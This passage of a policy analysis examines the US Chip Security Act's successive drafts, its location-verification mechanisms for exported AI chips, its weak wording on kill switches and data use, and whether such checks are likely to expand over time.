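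The bill's sponsors describe the same purpose. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) presents the bill as a measure against smuggling to foreign adversaries. There is little reason to doubt that this is the sponsors' aim, but it is less clear whether the bill's wording would hold a future Commerce Department to it.

### From the first bill to the defense bill

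Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House bill in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version on March 26, 2026, by 42 votes to 0, according to American Compass, a conservative think tank. On June 28, Huizenga submitted another version as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, a defense bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. Attaching a measure to that bill greatly improves its chances of becoming law.

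By July, the Act was also in a package of changes to the Senate's defense bill, according to a news report republished by Senator Banks's office (2026). Support grew in November after the scandal over Huang and Megaspeed. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that lawmakers circulated revised wording that month, and that the Republican speaker of the House and the Democratic leader supported adding chip restrictions to the final bill.

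Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval on December 3, 2026, when he agreed to include the Act shortly before Huang testified there. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, cites people familiar with the talks as saying that the Act and two other chip bills had changed little. As of December 4, congressional leaders had not released the final text, and Congress still had to pass the defense bill.

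The June version is therefore probably a good guide to what would become law. But small changes in wording made a large difference between the earlier versions, especially where "may" replaced "shall", the usual legal word for "must". The table compares the *Chip Security Act* as introduced in May 2025 (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) with the committee's March version and the June text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The March entries rely on the passages that a blog post, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), quotes and describes.

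| Provision | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requiring a mechanism on exported chips | Shall, within 180 days | Shall, within one year | Shall, within one year |
| What the mechanism has to do | Verify location | Show whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern | Same as March |
| Making companies report problems to BIS | Shall, within 180 days | Shall, in a final rule within one year | May, in a final rule within one year |
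| Studying further mechanisms | Shall, within one year | Shall, within two years | Shall, within two years |
| Requiring further mechanisms that Commerce finds appropriate | Shall | May | May |
| Keeping a record of each chip's location and end user | May | May | May |

An August 2025 draft had already extended the main deadline from 180 days to one year. Rehman assumes that pressure from the Semiconductor Industry Association caused the delays. This is a guess, but a plausible one, since the association opposed the bill as "potentially infeasible".

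Replacing "shall" with "may" removes the Commerce Department's duty to act but leaves its power in place. The department could now skip the reporting rule and never require a further mechanism, but it could also still impose both. The softer wording therefore helps chipmakers if the department is reluctant to act, but it doesn't protect anyone if the department wants to go further.

Other changes did narrow the bill. The May 2025 version would have required Commerce to look for additional mechanisms that would serve, among other things, "any national security or foreign policy objective" it considered appropriate. Commerce would also have had to study workload verification, which checks what a chip is computing, and ways to modify the functionality of illegally acquired chips. The June text contains none of this language.

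These deletions are good evidence for the supporters' view that people notice and resist broad powers when Congress writes them down in public. But the deletions are less complete than they look, because Commerce would still have to study "any other method" it considers appropriate for preventing unauthorized use, access or exploitation of chips. Workload verification fits that description even though the drafters no longer name it.

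### Which chips and which countries

The list of covered products is the most narrowly written part of the Act. It identifies products by export classification numbers, the codes BIS uses to group controlled goods. It excludes ordinary CPUs, chips that mainly route network traffic, and chips that companies don't design or market for data centers. The Act would require Commerce to keep revising the definition so that it covers only data-center products. Commerce would have to ignore the Act's plain wording to use it to require location checks on phones or gaming PCs.

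The Act still only partly fixes which data-center products are covered. BIS decides which chips fall under each classification number, so it could bring in a less powerful AI chip by lowering a performance threshold. The Act also covers "functionally equivalent or substantially similar items". This flexibility is well justified, because Nvidia has previously designed chips to fall just below the thresholds.

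The Act is looser about countries. A "destination of concern" is a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China, or "any other country determined by the Secretary" of Commerce. The Act does not require the Secretary to apply any test or notify Congress when adding a country. If the United States fell out with a friendly government in the Gulf, Commerce could add that country and use the same checks to keep chips away from it.

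The mechanism has to show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a destination of concern, but BIS writes the export regulations that determine what is illegal. BIS changes these regulations often, as it did for Malaysia in November 2026. The Act's purpose is narrow in that it concerns export enforcement, but the policy being enforced could change a great deal without any change to the Act.

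The June text would require Commerce, before writing any rule, to assess mechanisms for verifying whether someone has illegally diverted "or accessed" a chip. The words "or accessed" extend the assessment beyond smuggling. Illegal access could include renting a chip remotely, which no location check can detect, so Commerce would need to consider information about users or their work. The requirement Commerce later imposes would cover only diversion, but by then the department would already have studied tools for detecting illegal access.

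### An open list of mechanisms

The May 2025 bill defined a chip security mechanism only as a security mechanism based on software, firmware or hardware, or a physical one. The Senate's companion bill used the same definition. The drafters later added examples. In the June text, the definition includes:

- Periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination.
- Periodic attestations that all chips are accounted for, by a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another entity that Commerce considers reliable.
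- Ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server.
- "Various other mechanisms", or combinations, that Commerce finds can show with significant confidence that nobody has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern.

An "attestation" by a company is a formal statement by people, not a signed reply from a chip. A company that qualified could therefore comply without any location technology. Commerce could let other companies comply through inspections, so the Act might never lead to continuous location attestation. Commerce could require different mechanisms for different regions and companies, such as pings from a new cloud company in Thailand and a yearly inventory from Microsoft.

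Supporters present this openness as an advantage. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund stresses that the bill doesn't mandate a specific technology and gives isolated data centers other ways to comply. That is a fair answer to companies worried about cost, but it weakens the claim that the bill specifies the mechanism. If Commerce can approve any method that works, the bill's list of examples does little to limit which methods are used.

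The function a mechanism must perform is a better limit. Under the first set of requirements, the mechanism must enable "reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone illegally to a destination of concern, using techniques feasible on the day the Act becomes law. Commerce would have trouble using this function to justify a requirement to record training runs, because such a record wouldn't show which country a chip was in.

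The June text sets a looser limit on what it calls enhanced mechanisms. Commerce would have to study these within two years of enactment and then annually for the next three years. Within two years of completing a study, it could require any mechanism it found appropriate. If the Act became law in December 2026, the last study would be due in December 2031, and Commerce could impose new mechanisms based on it until about the end of 2033.

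The enhancements are supposed to improve the original mechanisms. Their permitted aims include detecting diversion, monitoring smuggling intermediaries, and improving compliance with the Export Control Reform Act as a whole. Export controls now restrict who can rent chips, so Commerce could reasonably argue that checks on users or workloads serve the last aim. A company could also reasonably reply that an enhancement to a location check has to remain a location check.

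### Who would hold the data

The Action Fund argues that privacy concerns are misplaced because companies would receive the location data and tell the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The original bill would similarly have required license holders to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had reached the wrong user or had been tampered with.

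The June text lets Commerce set a much lower threshold. A company might have to report whenever a mechanism, after a reasonable time for checks and repairs, still *failed to confirm* that a chip had not gone to a destination of concern. A chip that had simply stopped replying could meet this test without any evidence of smuggling. In the earlier example, five lawful chips a day in a 100,000-chip fleet still fail after a three-day grace period. At that rate, companies would send BIS about 1,800 reports a year about owners who had done nothing wrong.

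The lower threshold is reasonable because a competent smuggler's chips would go silent. But a system that reports silence gives the government more data about honest owners than one that reports only credible evidence of diversion.

Commerce could also collect data directly. It "may" verify the ownership and location of any exported chip in whatever way it considers appropriate, and may keep a record of every covered chip, including its location and current end user. These powers were in the original bill too, so the Action Fund's assurance that data "stays with companies unless there's a problem to report" was never a legal limit, only a description of one way Commerce might choose to run the system.

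The power to demand information for this record has grown. In May 2025 it applied only to holders of a license or other export authorization. By June 2026 it covered anyone involved in the design, manufacture, sale, physical security, oversight, distribution, export or licensed transfer of an exported chip. That could include a security contractor at a data center in Johor.

Commerce would have practical reasons to use the power. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, which opposes the bill, argues that BIS might not be able to interpret even accurate location data without more context. If BIS began by collecting locations, it would therefore probably soon want a list of users.

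Some supporters already have other uses in mind. Rehman wants Congress to make the record mandatory, partly because it could help verify a future treaty on AI. This might be an excellent use, but it is not why Congress is considering the checks. The June text does not limit what Commerce may do with the record, how long it may keep it or which other agencies may see it.

The Act has two confidentiality provisions. One directs Commerce to "prioritize mitigation of confidentiality and cybersecurity risk" when it develops enhanced mechanisms. It doesn't apply to the first set of mechanisms, and an agency can prioritize confidentiality while collecting sensitive data. The other applies section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act, which generally keeps licensing and enforcement information from the public unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that releasing it is in the national interest.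 This would protect a cloud company's chip locations from competitors, but it would do little to restrict use of the information inside the government, because the same section directs agencies to share information relevant to export enforcement.

BIS may have too few people to do much with the data at first. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the March version would require the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, costing $12 million through 2031. They would write regulations, process license applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. Ten people couldn't spend an hour on each of 100 alarms a day, so companies would probably do most of the checking, as the Action Fund expects. But a small staff can maintain a large database, and a later Congress could fund more analysts.

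### Does the Act forbid kill switches?

Nvidia's public slogan against chip tracking includes "no kill switches". The Action Fund replies that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, backdoors and spyware. As proof, it quotes a draft of the Act's rule of construction, a clause that governs how a law is interpreted. Under that clause, the Act may not be construed as requiring mechanisms that could hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism".

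A clause like that rules out an interpretation of the law but doesn't ban kill switches. Suppose a lease includes the sentence "Nothing in this lease requires the landlord to install cameras." The tenant can't insist on cameras, but the landlord can still install them if another part of the lease or the law allows it. To ban cameras, the lease would have to state that the landlord may not install them.

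The May 2025 bill had no rule of construction, so adding one was an improvement. Under the June text, nothing in the Act "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require a kill switch, so Commerce could not claim that Congress had ordered it to require one. That wording leaves open whether Commerce could choose to do so.

Commerce would have a weak case for requiring a kill switch under the first set of requirements, because those mechanisms have to verify whether someone has diverted a chip, and a kill switch doesn't do that. It would have a better argument under the enhanced mechanisms, because the department must study ways to prevent unauthorized use, and a remote shutdown is one. Its lawyers could argue that Congress left it to the department to decide whether to require a kill switch.

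A chipmaker's lawyers would answer that Congress mentioned kill switches and geofencing only to exclude them, and that neither improves a location check. A judge might well agree. But the word "direct" complicates their argument, because drafters who wanted to deny Commerce the power could have written "authorize" or "may not". The table compares the three wordings.

| Wording | Kill switch requirement under the Act | Kill switch requirement under other export law |
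|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the Act "may be construed to direct" Commerce to require one (June 2026) | Possible, if another clause gives Commerce the power | Possible, if that law gives Commerce the power |
| Nothing in the Act may be construed to *authorize* Commerce to require one | Barred | Possible, if that law gives Commerce the power |
| Commerce *may not* require one under the Act or any other law | Barred | Barred |

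The June text uses the same weak wording for several other assurances. It doesn't direct Commerce to require mechanisms that meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity, or location checks that need hardware changes, but it doesn't prohibit either. The words "backdoor" and "spyware" don't appear in the text, so the claim that the Act bans them depends on how one interprets the cybersecurity clause.

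The rule of construction also covers chips inside the United States, but it matters less there because the main requirement applies only to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. Commerce would therefore have no obvious basis in the Act for requiring checks on a chip that had never left the United States.

The Action Fund is right that the Act would not itself create a kill switch, and that ping software could report a chip's location without being able to turn the chip off. But although the June text doesn't mandate a kill switch, it doesn't forbid one either, so foreign buyers could not rely on it for that protection.

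### How much rulemaking restrains Commerce

The Act would leave most of the details to regulations, including how often to check, how long to wait before reporting a failure and who receives the results. Rulemaking can restrain an agency. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how federal agencies operate, usually requires an agency to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them. People harmed by the final rule can ask a court to strike it down as arbitrary.

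Most of that law doesn't apply to export controls. Section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act (50 U.S.C. 4821) exempts functions under that act from the provisions on notice and comment and on judicial review. Companies can still bring constitutional claims or argue that an agency has clearly exceeded its powers. But the second kind of claim seldom succeeds, and the Supreme Court compared it to a Hail Mary pass in a 2025 case about nuclear waste.

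The November 2026 rule on Southeast Asia and remote computing shows how quickly BIS can act. Commerce issued it on November 16, according to Lau and colleagues, and the new license requirement for Malaysia and four other countries took effect on November 19. It was an interim final rule, which an agency can put into effect before considering public comments.

The Chip Security Act would restore some public involvement. In the June text, Commerce would have to:

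- Consult the public while it assessed possible mechanisms, and report to Congress within 210 days.
- Publish proposed regulations within 270 days and ask for feedback on who must comply, how to share information securely and how to submit reports.
- Explain how the rules could work in countries with data privacy or data localization laws, which can require companies to keep data inside the country.
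- Issue a final rule within one year, "in robust consultation with the public".

This would be far better than three days' notice. The drafters want Commerce to consult privacy and cybersecurity experts, among others, and the early report would give critics a chance to object before Commerce published a rule. But if Commerce used all the time allowed, it would have only 95 days between the proposed and final rules to receive and read comments and make changes.

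Commerce would also decide what "robust consultation" means, because it must consult the public "in a manner determined appropriate by the Secretary". There is no minimum comment period and no duty to answer objections. The June text uses "shall" for engagement with experts and companies before the report to Congress, but only "should" for engagement before the rule itself.

The greatest weakness is in the Act's administrative provisions, which apply section 1762 to the Act as it applies to other export controls. The Act therefore restores some consultation but not the usual means of enforcing it. If Commerce held one short meeting and described it as robust consultation, a company would probably have no claim under the Administrative Procedure Act.

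Congress would have more influence than the courts. Commerce would have to send Congress a yearly report identifying any enhanced mechanisms it planned to require. The reports would be unclassified, but Commerce could put sensitive details in a classified annex. Section 1762 also requires that two congressional committees receive advance notice of proposed changes to the export regulations.

Congress would still get more warning before Commerce relaxed the rules than before it expanded them. To waive a requirement because it hurt US competitiveness, Commerce would have to give 30 days' notice with a detailed quantitative analysis. Before requiring an enhanced mechanism, it would have to identify the mechanism in a report, but the June text sets no waiting period between the two.

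Chipmakers could still make expansion politically difficult. Eastland reports that Nvidia led a successful lobbying campaign in 2025 to remove a different chip bill, the GAIN AI Act, from the defense bill. A company with that much influence would probably notice and fight a costly new requirement. It would have less reason to fight a new government use of data it was already collecting, because that use might cost it nothing.

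### What BIS can already do through licenses

BIS can require location checks on many exports without the Chip Security Act. The Congressional Budget Office points out that exporters of advanced AI chips already need a license and that current law gives them no presumption of approval. The office therefore doesn't count additional license requirements, including ones about chip security mechanisms, as new federal mandates. For example, BIS could approve a sale to Malaysia on the condition that the buyer's chips answer a daily ping.

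The US government already attaches conditions to chip exports, such as the independent testing it required for H200 sales to China. A condition about location, or even about workloads, would use the same type of power. An exporter could refuse the condition but would risk losing the sale.

License conditions make the argument that law can keep location checks narrow much weaker. One of the June text's rules of construction preserves the government's other enforcement authority under export control law, and nothing else in the Act restricts licensing. Even if a court decided that Commerce could not require a kill switch as an enhanced mechanism, BIS might still be able to make one a condition of a particular license.

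Expansion through licenses would also be harder for the public to see. Regulations are published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, but licenses are individual decisions, and their contents are generally confidential under section 1761(h). That provision protects a company's location data, but it could also hide new conditions BIS places on the company.

The H200 approvals show how long licensing decisions can take to become public. According to Lau and colleagues, Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, released records on November 19, 2026 showing that by May 11 the department had cleared Chinese companies to buy almost 880,000 chips from Nvidia and AMD. Congressional oversight worked in this case, but six months late and during a scandal. An unusual data requirement in a few dozen licenses would attract much less attention.

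The Act would still add to Commerce's powers. It covers exported AI chips whether or not the sale needs a license, so it would reach allied countries that BIS currently exempts. The Congressional Budget Office also identifies one new mandate in the March version, which would require unlicensed parties in the chip business to give Commerce information on request. The office expects them to have the information readily available and compliance to cost less than $214 million, the threshold federal law uses to identify expensive mandates.

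Even if opponents of location checks defeated the Chip Security Act, BIS could still use its existing powers to require checks through licenses. Those checks would come without the Act's reports to Congress or its public consultation, so people worried about scope creep might get more protection from a tightly written Act than from no act at all.

### Drafting that would bind more tightly

The most useful addition would be a limit on how the government may use the data. Congress could let Commerce use information about a chip's location, owner or end user only to detect, investigate and prosecute illegal diversion, and require Commerce to delete it after a fixed period unless it is needed for an investigation. Other agencies could see it only for the same purpose or with a court order. Evidence of other serious crimes would be harder to handle. Few people would want Commerce to ignore evidence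 that a terrorist group was renting GPUs, so the law would need a narrow exception. A general exception for "national security" would leave almost no limit, because the entire system exists for that purpose.

Congress would settle the argument over kill switches if, instead of stating what the Act does not direct, it provided that Commerce may not require a kill switch, geofencing or workload monitoring under this Act, through a license condition or under any other export control power. But a complete ban might lead BIS to refuse some very risky sales that it might currently allow on the condition that the chip works only inside one building. Congress could allow such a condition when the buyer asked for it, though a buyer desperate for chips might not have much choice.

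A closed list of mechanisms would remove Commerce's power to approve "various other mechanisms". If engineers found a better way to measure distance in 2028, a literal reading of the list could also force companies to wait for Congress before using it to comply. A limit on what a check may reveal would work better. Commerce could approve any new method that revealed only a chip's identity, its approximate location and the time of the check. Inspectors and auditors would need separate rules, since they inevitably see more.

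An expiry date would force Congress to decide whether the checks had worked. The June text has no expiry date, although its yearly studies end after about five years. Congress could set the whole requirement to expire then too, and decide whether to renew it based on how many diverted chips the checks had found. But the firmware would stay on the chips after the law expired, and BIS could continue the checks through licenses unless the expiry covered those too. Congress might also renew the requirement with hardly any debate in another must-pass defense bill, the same way it is likely to pass it now.

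Congress could restore ordinary court review with a short amendment that removes the reference to section 1762 and states that the Administrative Procedure Act applies to rules under the Chip Security Act. Companies could then sue if Commerce ignored important objections or added a mechanism without proper notice. Lawsuits could delay urgent changes, such as those needed after someone discovers a way to fake location results. However, the Administrative Procedure Act already lets agencies skip advance notice for good cause, which should cover such an emergency.

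Most of these limits would depend on outside audits. A kill switch requirement would be hard to hide, because chipmakers would have to write the firmware and researchers could examine it, but misuse of a database may leave no trace visible outside the agency. Congress could require Commerce to log each search of the record, with the official's name and reason, and have the Government Accountability Office check a random sample every year and publish the results. Export control law already preserves that office's access to confidential licensing information, so Congress would mainly need to order the audit and pay for it.

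A later Congress could amend even a well-audited statute, and Representative Foster already plans another bill.

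## The argument that location checks will expand

Foster wants advanced chips to check for a license before they run. He said so in 2025, before Congress had a bill on chip location. People who expect location checks to expand give plans like his more weight than the wording of the first statute. Once millions of chips can identify themselves to a server and respond to its requests, officials may add other requirements.

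### What counts as scope creep

Privacy scholars usually call scope creep "function creep". Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, pointed out that hundreds of publications used the term every year but nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. He defined it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity".

A system's proper activity is the job it is supposed to do. A change is transformative if the system ends up doing a different kind of job, and imperceptible if the change looks like more of the same while it is happening. The AI Now Institute, a US research group, gives the everyday example of an employer that uses a system to control who may enter its grounds, then uses the same system to track attendance or check for face masks.

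Adding Thailand to a system that already checks chips in Malaysia would expand the system's coverage without changing its purpose. The purpose would change if BIS let US trade negotiators search the location records to see how much computing power a partner country had. A tool for catching smugglers would then also provide economic intelligence about friendly governments, and this would require no new rule or change to the chips.

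The word "creep" is a criticism because, as Koops remarks, it suggests stealth as well as slowness. It is therefore useful to distinguish creep from an extension that a legislature openly debates and passes. If Congress passed a law requiring exported chips to check a license before running, the system would grow a great deal, but everyone would have had a chance to object. A new policy can also pursue a similar aim with different tools, without expanding the location system.

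An online explainer of Koops's idea, *Function creep*, mentions that in the typical case, people also would not have accepted the new use at launch. This test is helpful, but it requires guessing what they would have said.

Legal limits work much better against scope creep than against open expansion of location checks. Audits and rules on data use can expose a quiet change, but they can't stop a later Congress from openly expanding the checks. A cloud company in Johor deciding whether to buy American chips has reason to worry about both.

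### Six ways the system could grow

| Direction | Example | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| More products | Checks on less powerful chips | A longer list, and firmware for any chip that can't yet answer |
| Domestic chips | Checks on chips in US data centers | New legal authority, but little new technology |
| More data | Records of who uses a chip or what it computes | New software for a plain ping system; much less for Fleet Intelligence, which already records activity |
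| Power to disable | A license to run | New controls on the chip itself |
| More recipients | Intelligence agencies or allied governments see the records | Permission to copy a database |
| Imitation | Another government demands the location of chips it exports or hosts | That government's own law |

Senator Warren, who backs the Chip Security Act, has already described its aim more broadly than the text does. Eastland reports that Warren said, before Huang testified, that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". The Act covers only data-center products. She was probably simplifying for a television audience.

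Domestic checks would be easy to build. *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (Reuters, 2025) reports, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips across its data centers for security. The main obstacle is that no law requires Google to report those locations to the government.

Other governments want information about chips too. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Malaysia has its own reasons to want those figures and doesn't need pings to get them, so the requirement isn't evidence of imitation. But a government that already collects import figures might well ask for location results once they exist.

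### The argument in four steps

The argument that location checks will expand goes roughly like this:

1. Once the system exists, putting it to a further use costs little.
2. New problems will make some further use attractive.
3. The people whom the new use affects will resist it weakly.
4. The bodies that set the limits can lift them.

If all of this is true, the system will probably outgrow its original purpose, even if everyone who voted for it was sincere.

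The legal scholar Eugene Volokh explained how such a process can operate in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), which predates proposals to track AI chips. He uses "slippery slope" for any situation in which one decision makes it materially more likely that other people will later make a second decision that supporters of the first oppose. Even if someone could draw a sensible line between the two decisions, the practical question is whether other voters, judges and legislators will draw it there.

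### Why a first step makes the next one cheaper

One of Volokh's examples is a plan to put police cameras on street lamps. Suppose 20% of voters want no cameras, 20% want cameras without face recognition, and 60% want cameras with it. Suppose also that 30% of those who want either kind of camera would vote no because of the cost, and that a proposal needs 55% to pass.

A plan for cameras with face recognition gets 42% of the vote and fails, but a plan for plain cameras gets 56% and passes. A few years later, a plan to add face recognition gets 60%, because the city has already paid for the cameras and the objection about cost has gone. Nobody has changed their mind about surveillance. The voters who wanted only plain cameras have helped bring about face recognition, the result they most wanted to avoid.

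The semiconductor industry's best-known objection to the Chip Security Act is that location checks are untested and may be infeasible. If the checks work, companies would lose that objection, and the same objection to the next proposal would be less convincing. They would then have to rely on arguments about privacy or government power.

Volokh suggests asking what information, tools, experience and legal power a first step would give the government, and what each would make easier. Location checks could give Commerce a register of chips and owners, a way to challenge each chip, and staff who know how to run both.

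But the savings depend heavily on the further use. Letting another agency read the results would cost almost nothing, since the landmark network costs the same however many officials see them. Adding a country would require a few landmarks and some enrollment. Reuters described stopping unlicensed chips from booting as more technologically complex than verifying their location. A ping system would supply only part of what disabling chips requires, mainly the keys and the register, and chipmakers would still have to build a control that a smuggler with physical possession of the chip couldn't remove.

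The low cost of a further use also matters only if cost is what prevented it before. If Congress badly wanted chips to need operating licenses, it could require licenses without requiring location checks.

### New problems and unenforced rules

Problems change what governments want from a system. The New York Times reported on October 29, 2026 that US intelligence officials considered a former Megaspeed executive to be a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Huang. By December 3, Commerce had put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. By then, Nvidia had also made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for foreign neoclouds, and the Chip Security Act had cleared its last obstacle to inclusion in the defense bill. Some of this was coming anyway, but Lau and colleagues say the scandal added momentum in Congress.

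Location checks could also create demand for stricter controls through what Volokh calls an enforcement-need slope. His example is a ban on marijuana. Some voters would rather have no ban, but once there is one, they dislike seeing people ignore it even more than they dislike harsh enforcement. A mild ban can therefore produce a majority for a strict ban that would have failed if proposed at the start.

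Suppose that two years after checks begin, 20,000 chips sold through a reseller in Malaysia have stopped responding and the reseller has dissolved. The chips are probably in China, where US investigators can't seize them. The checks would have revealed a large violation but provided no remedy, and somebody in Congress would surely ask why the chips still work. A shutdown command wouldn't reach chips that are kept offline, so the obvious next proposal would be to require chips to have a license to run.

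However, successful location checks could make expansion less likely. If they deterred most large-scale smuggling, there would be less demand for harsher measures, and BIS might approve sales that it now refuses. Volokh accepts that a first step sometimes makes a second less likely. New problems may also call for different tools. Renting chips to Chinese companies was perhaps the largest gap in the controls in 2026, and Commerce dealt with it by making sellers investigate their customers, because location checks could not have helped.

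### Who would resist

Many expansions would fall on those with little influence in Washington, such as a data center operator in Thailand and the companies that rent its GPUs. Volokh adds that people often reasonably ignore small changes because they are busy and each change hardly affects them. An extra field in a quarterly report is unlikely to provoke a campaign against it, even if it is the fifth added in three years.

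Nvidia is a counterexample. Senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the GAIN AI Act, told Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose it. Congress then dropped the act from the 2025 defense bill. Few industries facing new monitoring have a defender with that much money.

Nvidia's influence has proved fragile, though. A year later, the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills survived the stage at which the White House normally asks for final changes. Nvidia's interests also differ from its customers'. According to TechRadar, the company now supports legislation that would formally authorize the new restrictions on remote computing, so a foreign cloud company can't assume Nvidia will fight on its behalf.

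### Limits that later officials can lift

Congress can amend the Chip Security Act, and Commerce can rewrite its regulations. That alone proves very little, since legislatures can repeal almost any limit but leave many in place for decades. Officials can also use the same power to tighten a limit. This part of the argument is persuasive only if there is also some reason to expect officials to want the expansion.

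Defenders of a modest first step often reply that if we can stop now, we can also stop later. Volokh answers that a different group will make the later decision. A senator who supports location checks but opposes operating licenses will have only one vote on the licenses, and the senator's earlier vote for location checks may have made licenses easier for others to support.

Volokh thinks constitutional rights can help, because they prevent an ordinary majority from taking the second step. Those rights would give little protection to most buyers of exported chips, since the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organizations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution. In another of Volokh's examples, a city could make its cameras incompatible with face recognition, so that adding it later would again be expensive.

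Supporters of location checks also have a reason to want firm limits. Volokh points out that people may reject a useful first step only because they fear a second, which leaves everyone worse off if the second step would never have happened. A credible ban on operating licenses might therefore win votes for location checks.

The four premises together best support the prediction that location checks will expand in ways that are cheap and easy to overlook, such as more recipients, more countries or longer storage. They give weaker support to the prediction of a kill switch, the expansion that critics of the Chip Security Act discuss most, because it would be expensive to build, hard to hide and certain to provoke chipmakers.

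### Who makes this argument about chips

Privacy scholars and legal theorists have developed the scope-creep argument much more fully than anyone in the chip debate. Civil-liberties groups often make this argument about surveillance of people, but they have played little visible part in the dispute over chips, perhaps because the system monitors data centers rather than people.

Security lawyers at the Center for Cybersecurity Policy came closest to making this argument. Writing about the first version of the bill, they noted that Commerce would have to assess further mechanisms for verifying a chip's workload or modifying its functions. They thought it "very possible" that policymakers would go on to require kill switches, because influential researchers were already recommending something similar. They cited two January 2024 reports. RAND had proposed licenses that limit how much processing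 a chip can do and controls on which other chips it can connect to, and CNAS had proposed similar mechanisms.

The center's argument that location checks will expand has substance because it identifies both a legal opening and people who want to use it. But the center also wrote that manufacturers would "in effect" be installing a kill switch, which treats a study as a requirement. The June 2026 text no longer mentions modifying chips. The center's deeper worry is that hackers could find and exploit the mechanism, which would be a problem even if the government never expanded the checks.

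Shao (2026), a note in a New York University law journal, also examines the first version of the bill. Shao points to its broad definition of a security mechanism and to Commerce's duty to look for additional or replacement mechanisms. He connects the optional record of each chip's location and user with earlier proposals for a chip registry, which would put the record to wider use. His main complaint, though, is that the bill's vague wording could cause cybersecurity problems and fail to stop smuggling. He wants Congress to revise the bill, so he isn't arguing that any location check must lead to something worse.

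Industry-minded critics tend to talk about trust. DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* accepts that companies may have good commercial reasons to verify location, but warns that a government mandate would create an "impression" of growing US control over American AI technology. Buyers could react to that impression even if the location checks never expanded.

CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, warns against "unchecked surveillance" and raises the possibility of hardware that monitors users or can be disabled remotely. China has an obvious interest in chips that don't reveal they have been smuggled there, and CGTN doesn't explain how tracking would lead to disabling. It reasonably points out that US officials have hidden trackers in chip shipments, so they can enforce some controls without putting anything in the chip.

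Hoefer would rather monitor who buys chips and how they are used than check where the chips are. That monitoring would reveal more about customers than a location ping does, so some opponents of tracking would replace location checks with broader monitoring.

Supporters have answered the claim about backdoors more directly than the claim about expansion. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that ping software would be transparent, under the chip owner's control and separate from the computing work, like temperature monitoring. This is a good description of what a first version could look like, but an owner would also want to know what the government might require in later versions.

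### Foster's licenses to operate

Foster told Reuters in May 2025 that he wanted rules for tracking chips and rules to prevent a chip from booting if it wasn't properly licensed under export controls. The bill that Huizenga introduced later that month required the tracking but not the boot control.

Foster has said he will introduce a stricter bill in 2027. Under it, each advanced chip would need a license to operate and would have to verify that license before going online, Infobae reports. The Chip Security Act would only show where a diverted chip was, while Foster's plan could make the chip useless to whoever had it.

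If Congress passed this plan, the extension would happen openly. Foster has announced it twice, and chipmakers would have plenty of time to oppose it. He also had the idea before any law required location checks, so it cannot have come from them.

The plan still supports the expansion argument, because one of the sponsors of location checks has wanted operating licenses from the start. Volokh defends the rule of thumb that people who oppose a broad policy may reasonably be suspicious of a modest one if the same group is proposing both. That suspicion shouldn't extend to every supporter, since the House committee approved the March 2026 text unanimously and many of its members have never endorsed operating licenses.

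Foster's chances have improved since 2025 because his party, the Democrats, will control both chambers of Congress from January. A majority can still decide that location checks are enough, especially if chipmakers show that operating licenses would sometimes shut down honest customers.

### Reuse for international agreements

Some supporters hope that the system will eventually help governments verify a treaty on AI. Rehman would make Commerce's record of chip locations and users mandatory partly for this reason. Avellar and Grunewald instead propose using export controls to test methods that a later agreement could adopt. In Volokh's terms, this would reuse the government's experience rather than its information, as Rehman's proposal would.

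A treaty limiting the training of advanced AI would probably require a much larger system. If the United States and China signed one, China would be very unlikely to accept checks on its own data centers if American ones were exempt, so a tool built for exported chips would have to cover chips in the United States too. Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing, because their location wouldn't show whether they were being used for prohibited training. Avellar and Grunewald distinguish between checks on location, users and uses, and suggest that all three could help with a future agreement.

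Neither form of reuse has happened. If Commerce quietly gave its export records to treaty inspectors, that would clearly be scope creep, because owners would have supplied the information for export enforcement. A treaty that required the checks would also expand their use, but openly, after Senate debate and approval. Testing the methods without sharing the records wouldn't expand the location system, though it would make a later expansion easier.

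The further use might also be worth more than the original one, since a treaty that prevented a catastrophe would matter far more than stopping GPU smuggling. Calling the treaty's verification system "creep" would be a fair criticism of how governments had built it, but not necessarily a reason to oppose it.

### From exported chips to rented ones

The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule was the largest recent expansion of chip controls. Previously, the controls mostly covered where a chip went and who bought it. The new rule also covers who uses a chip over the internet.

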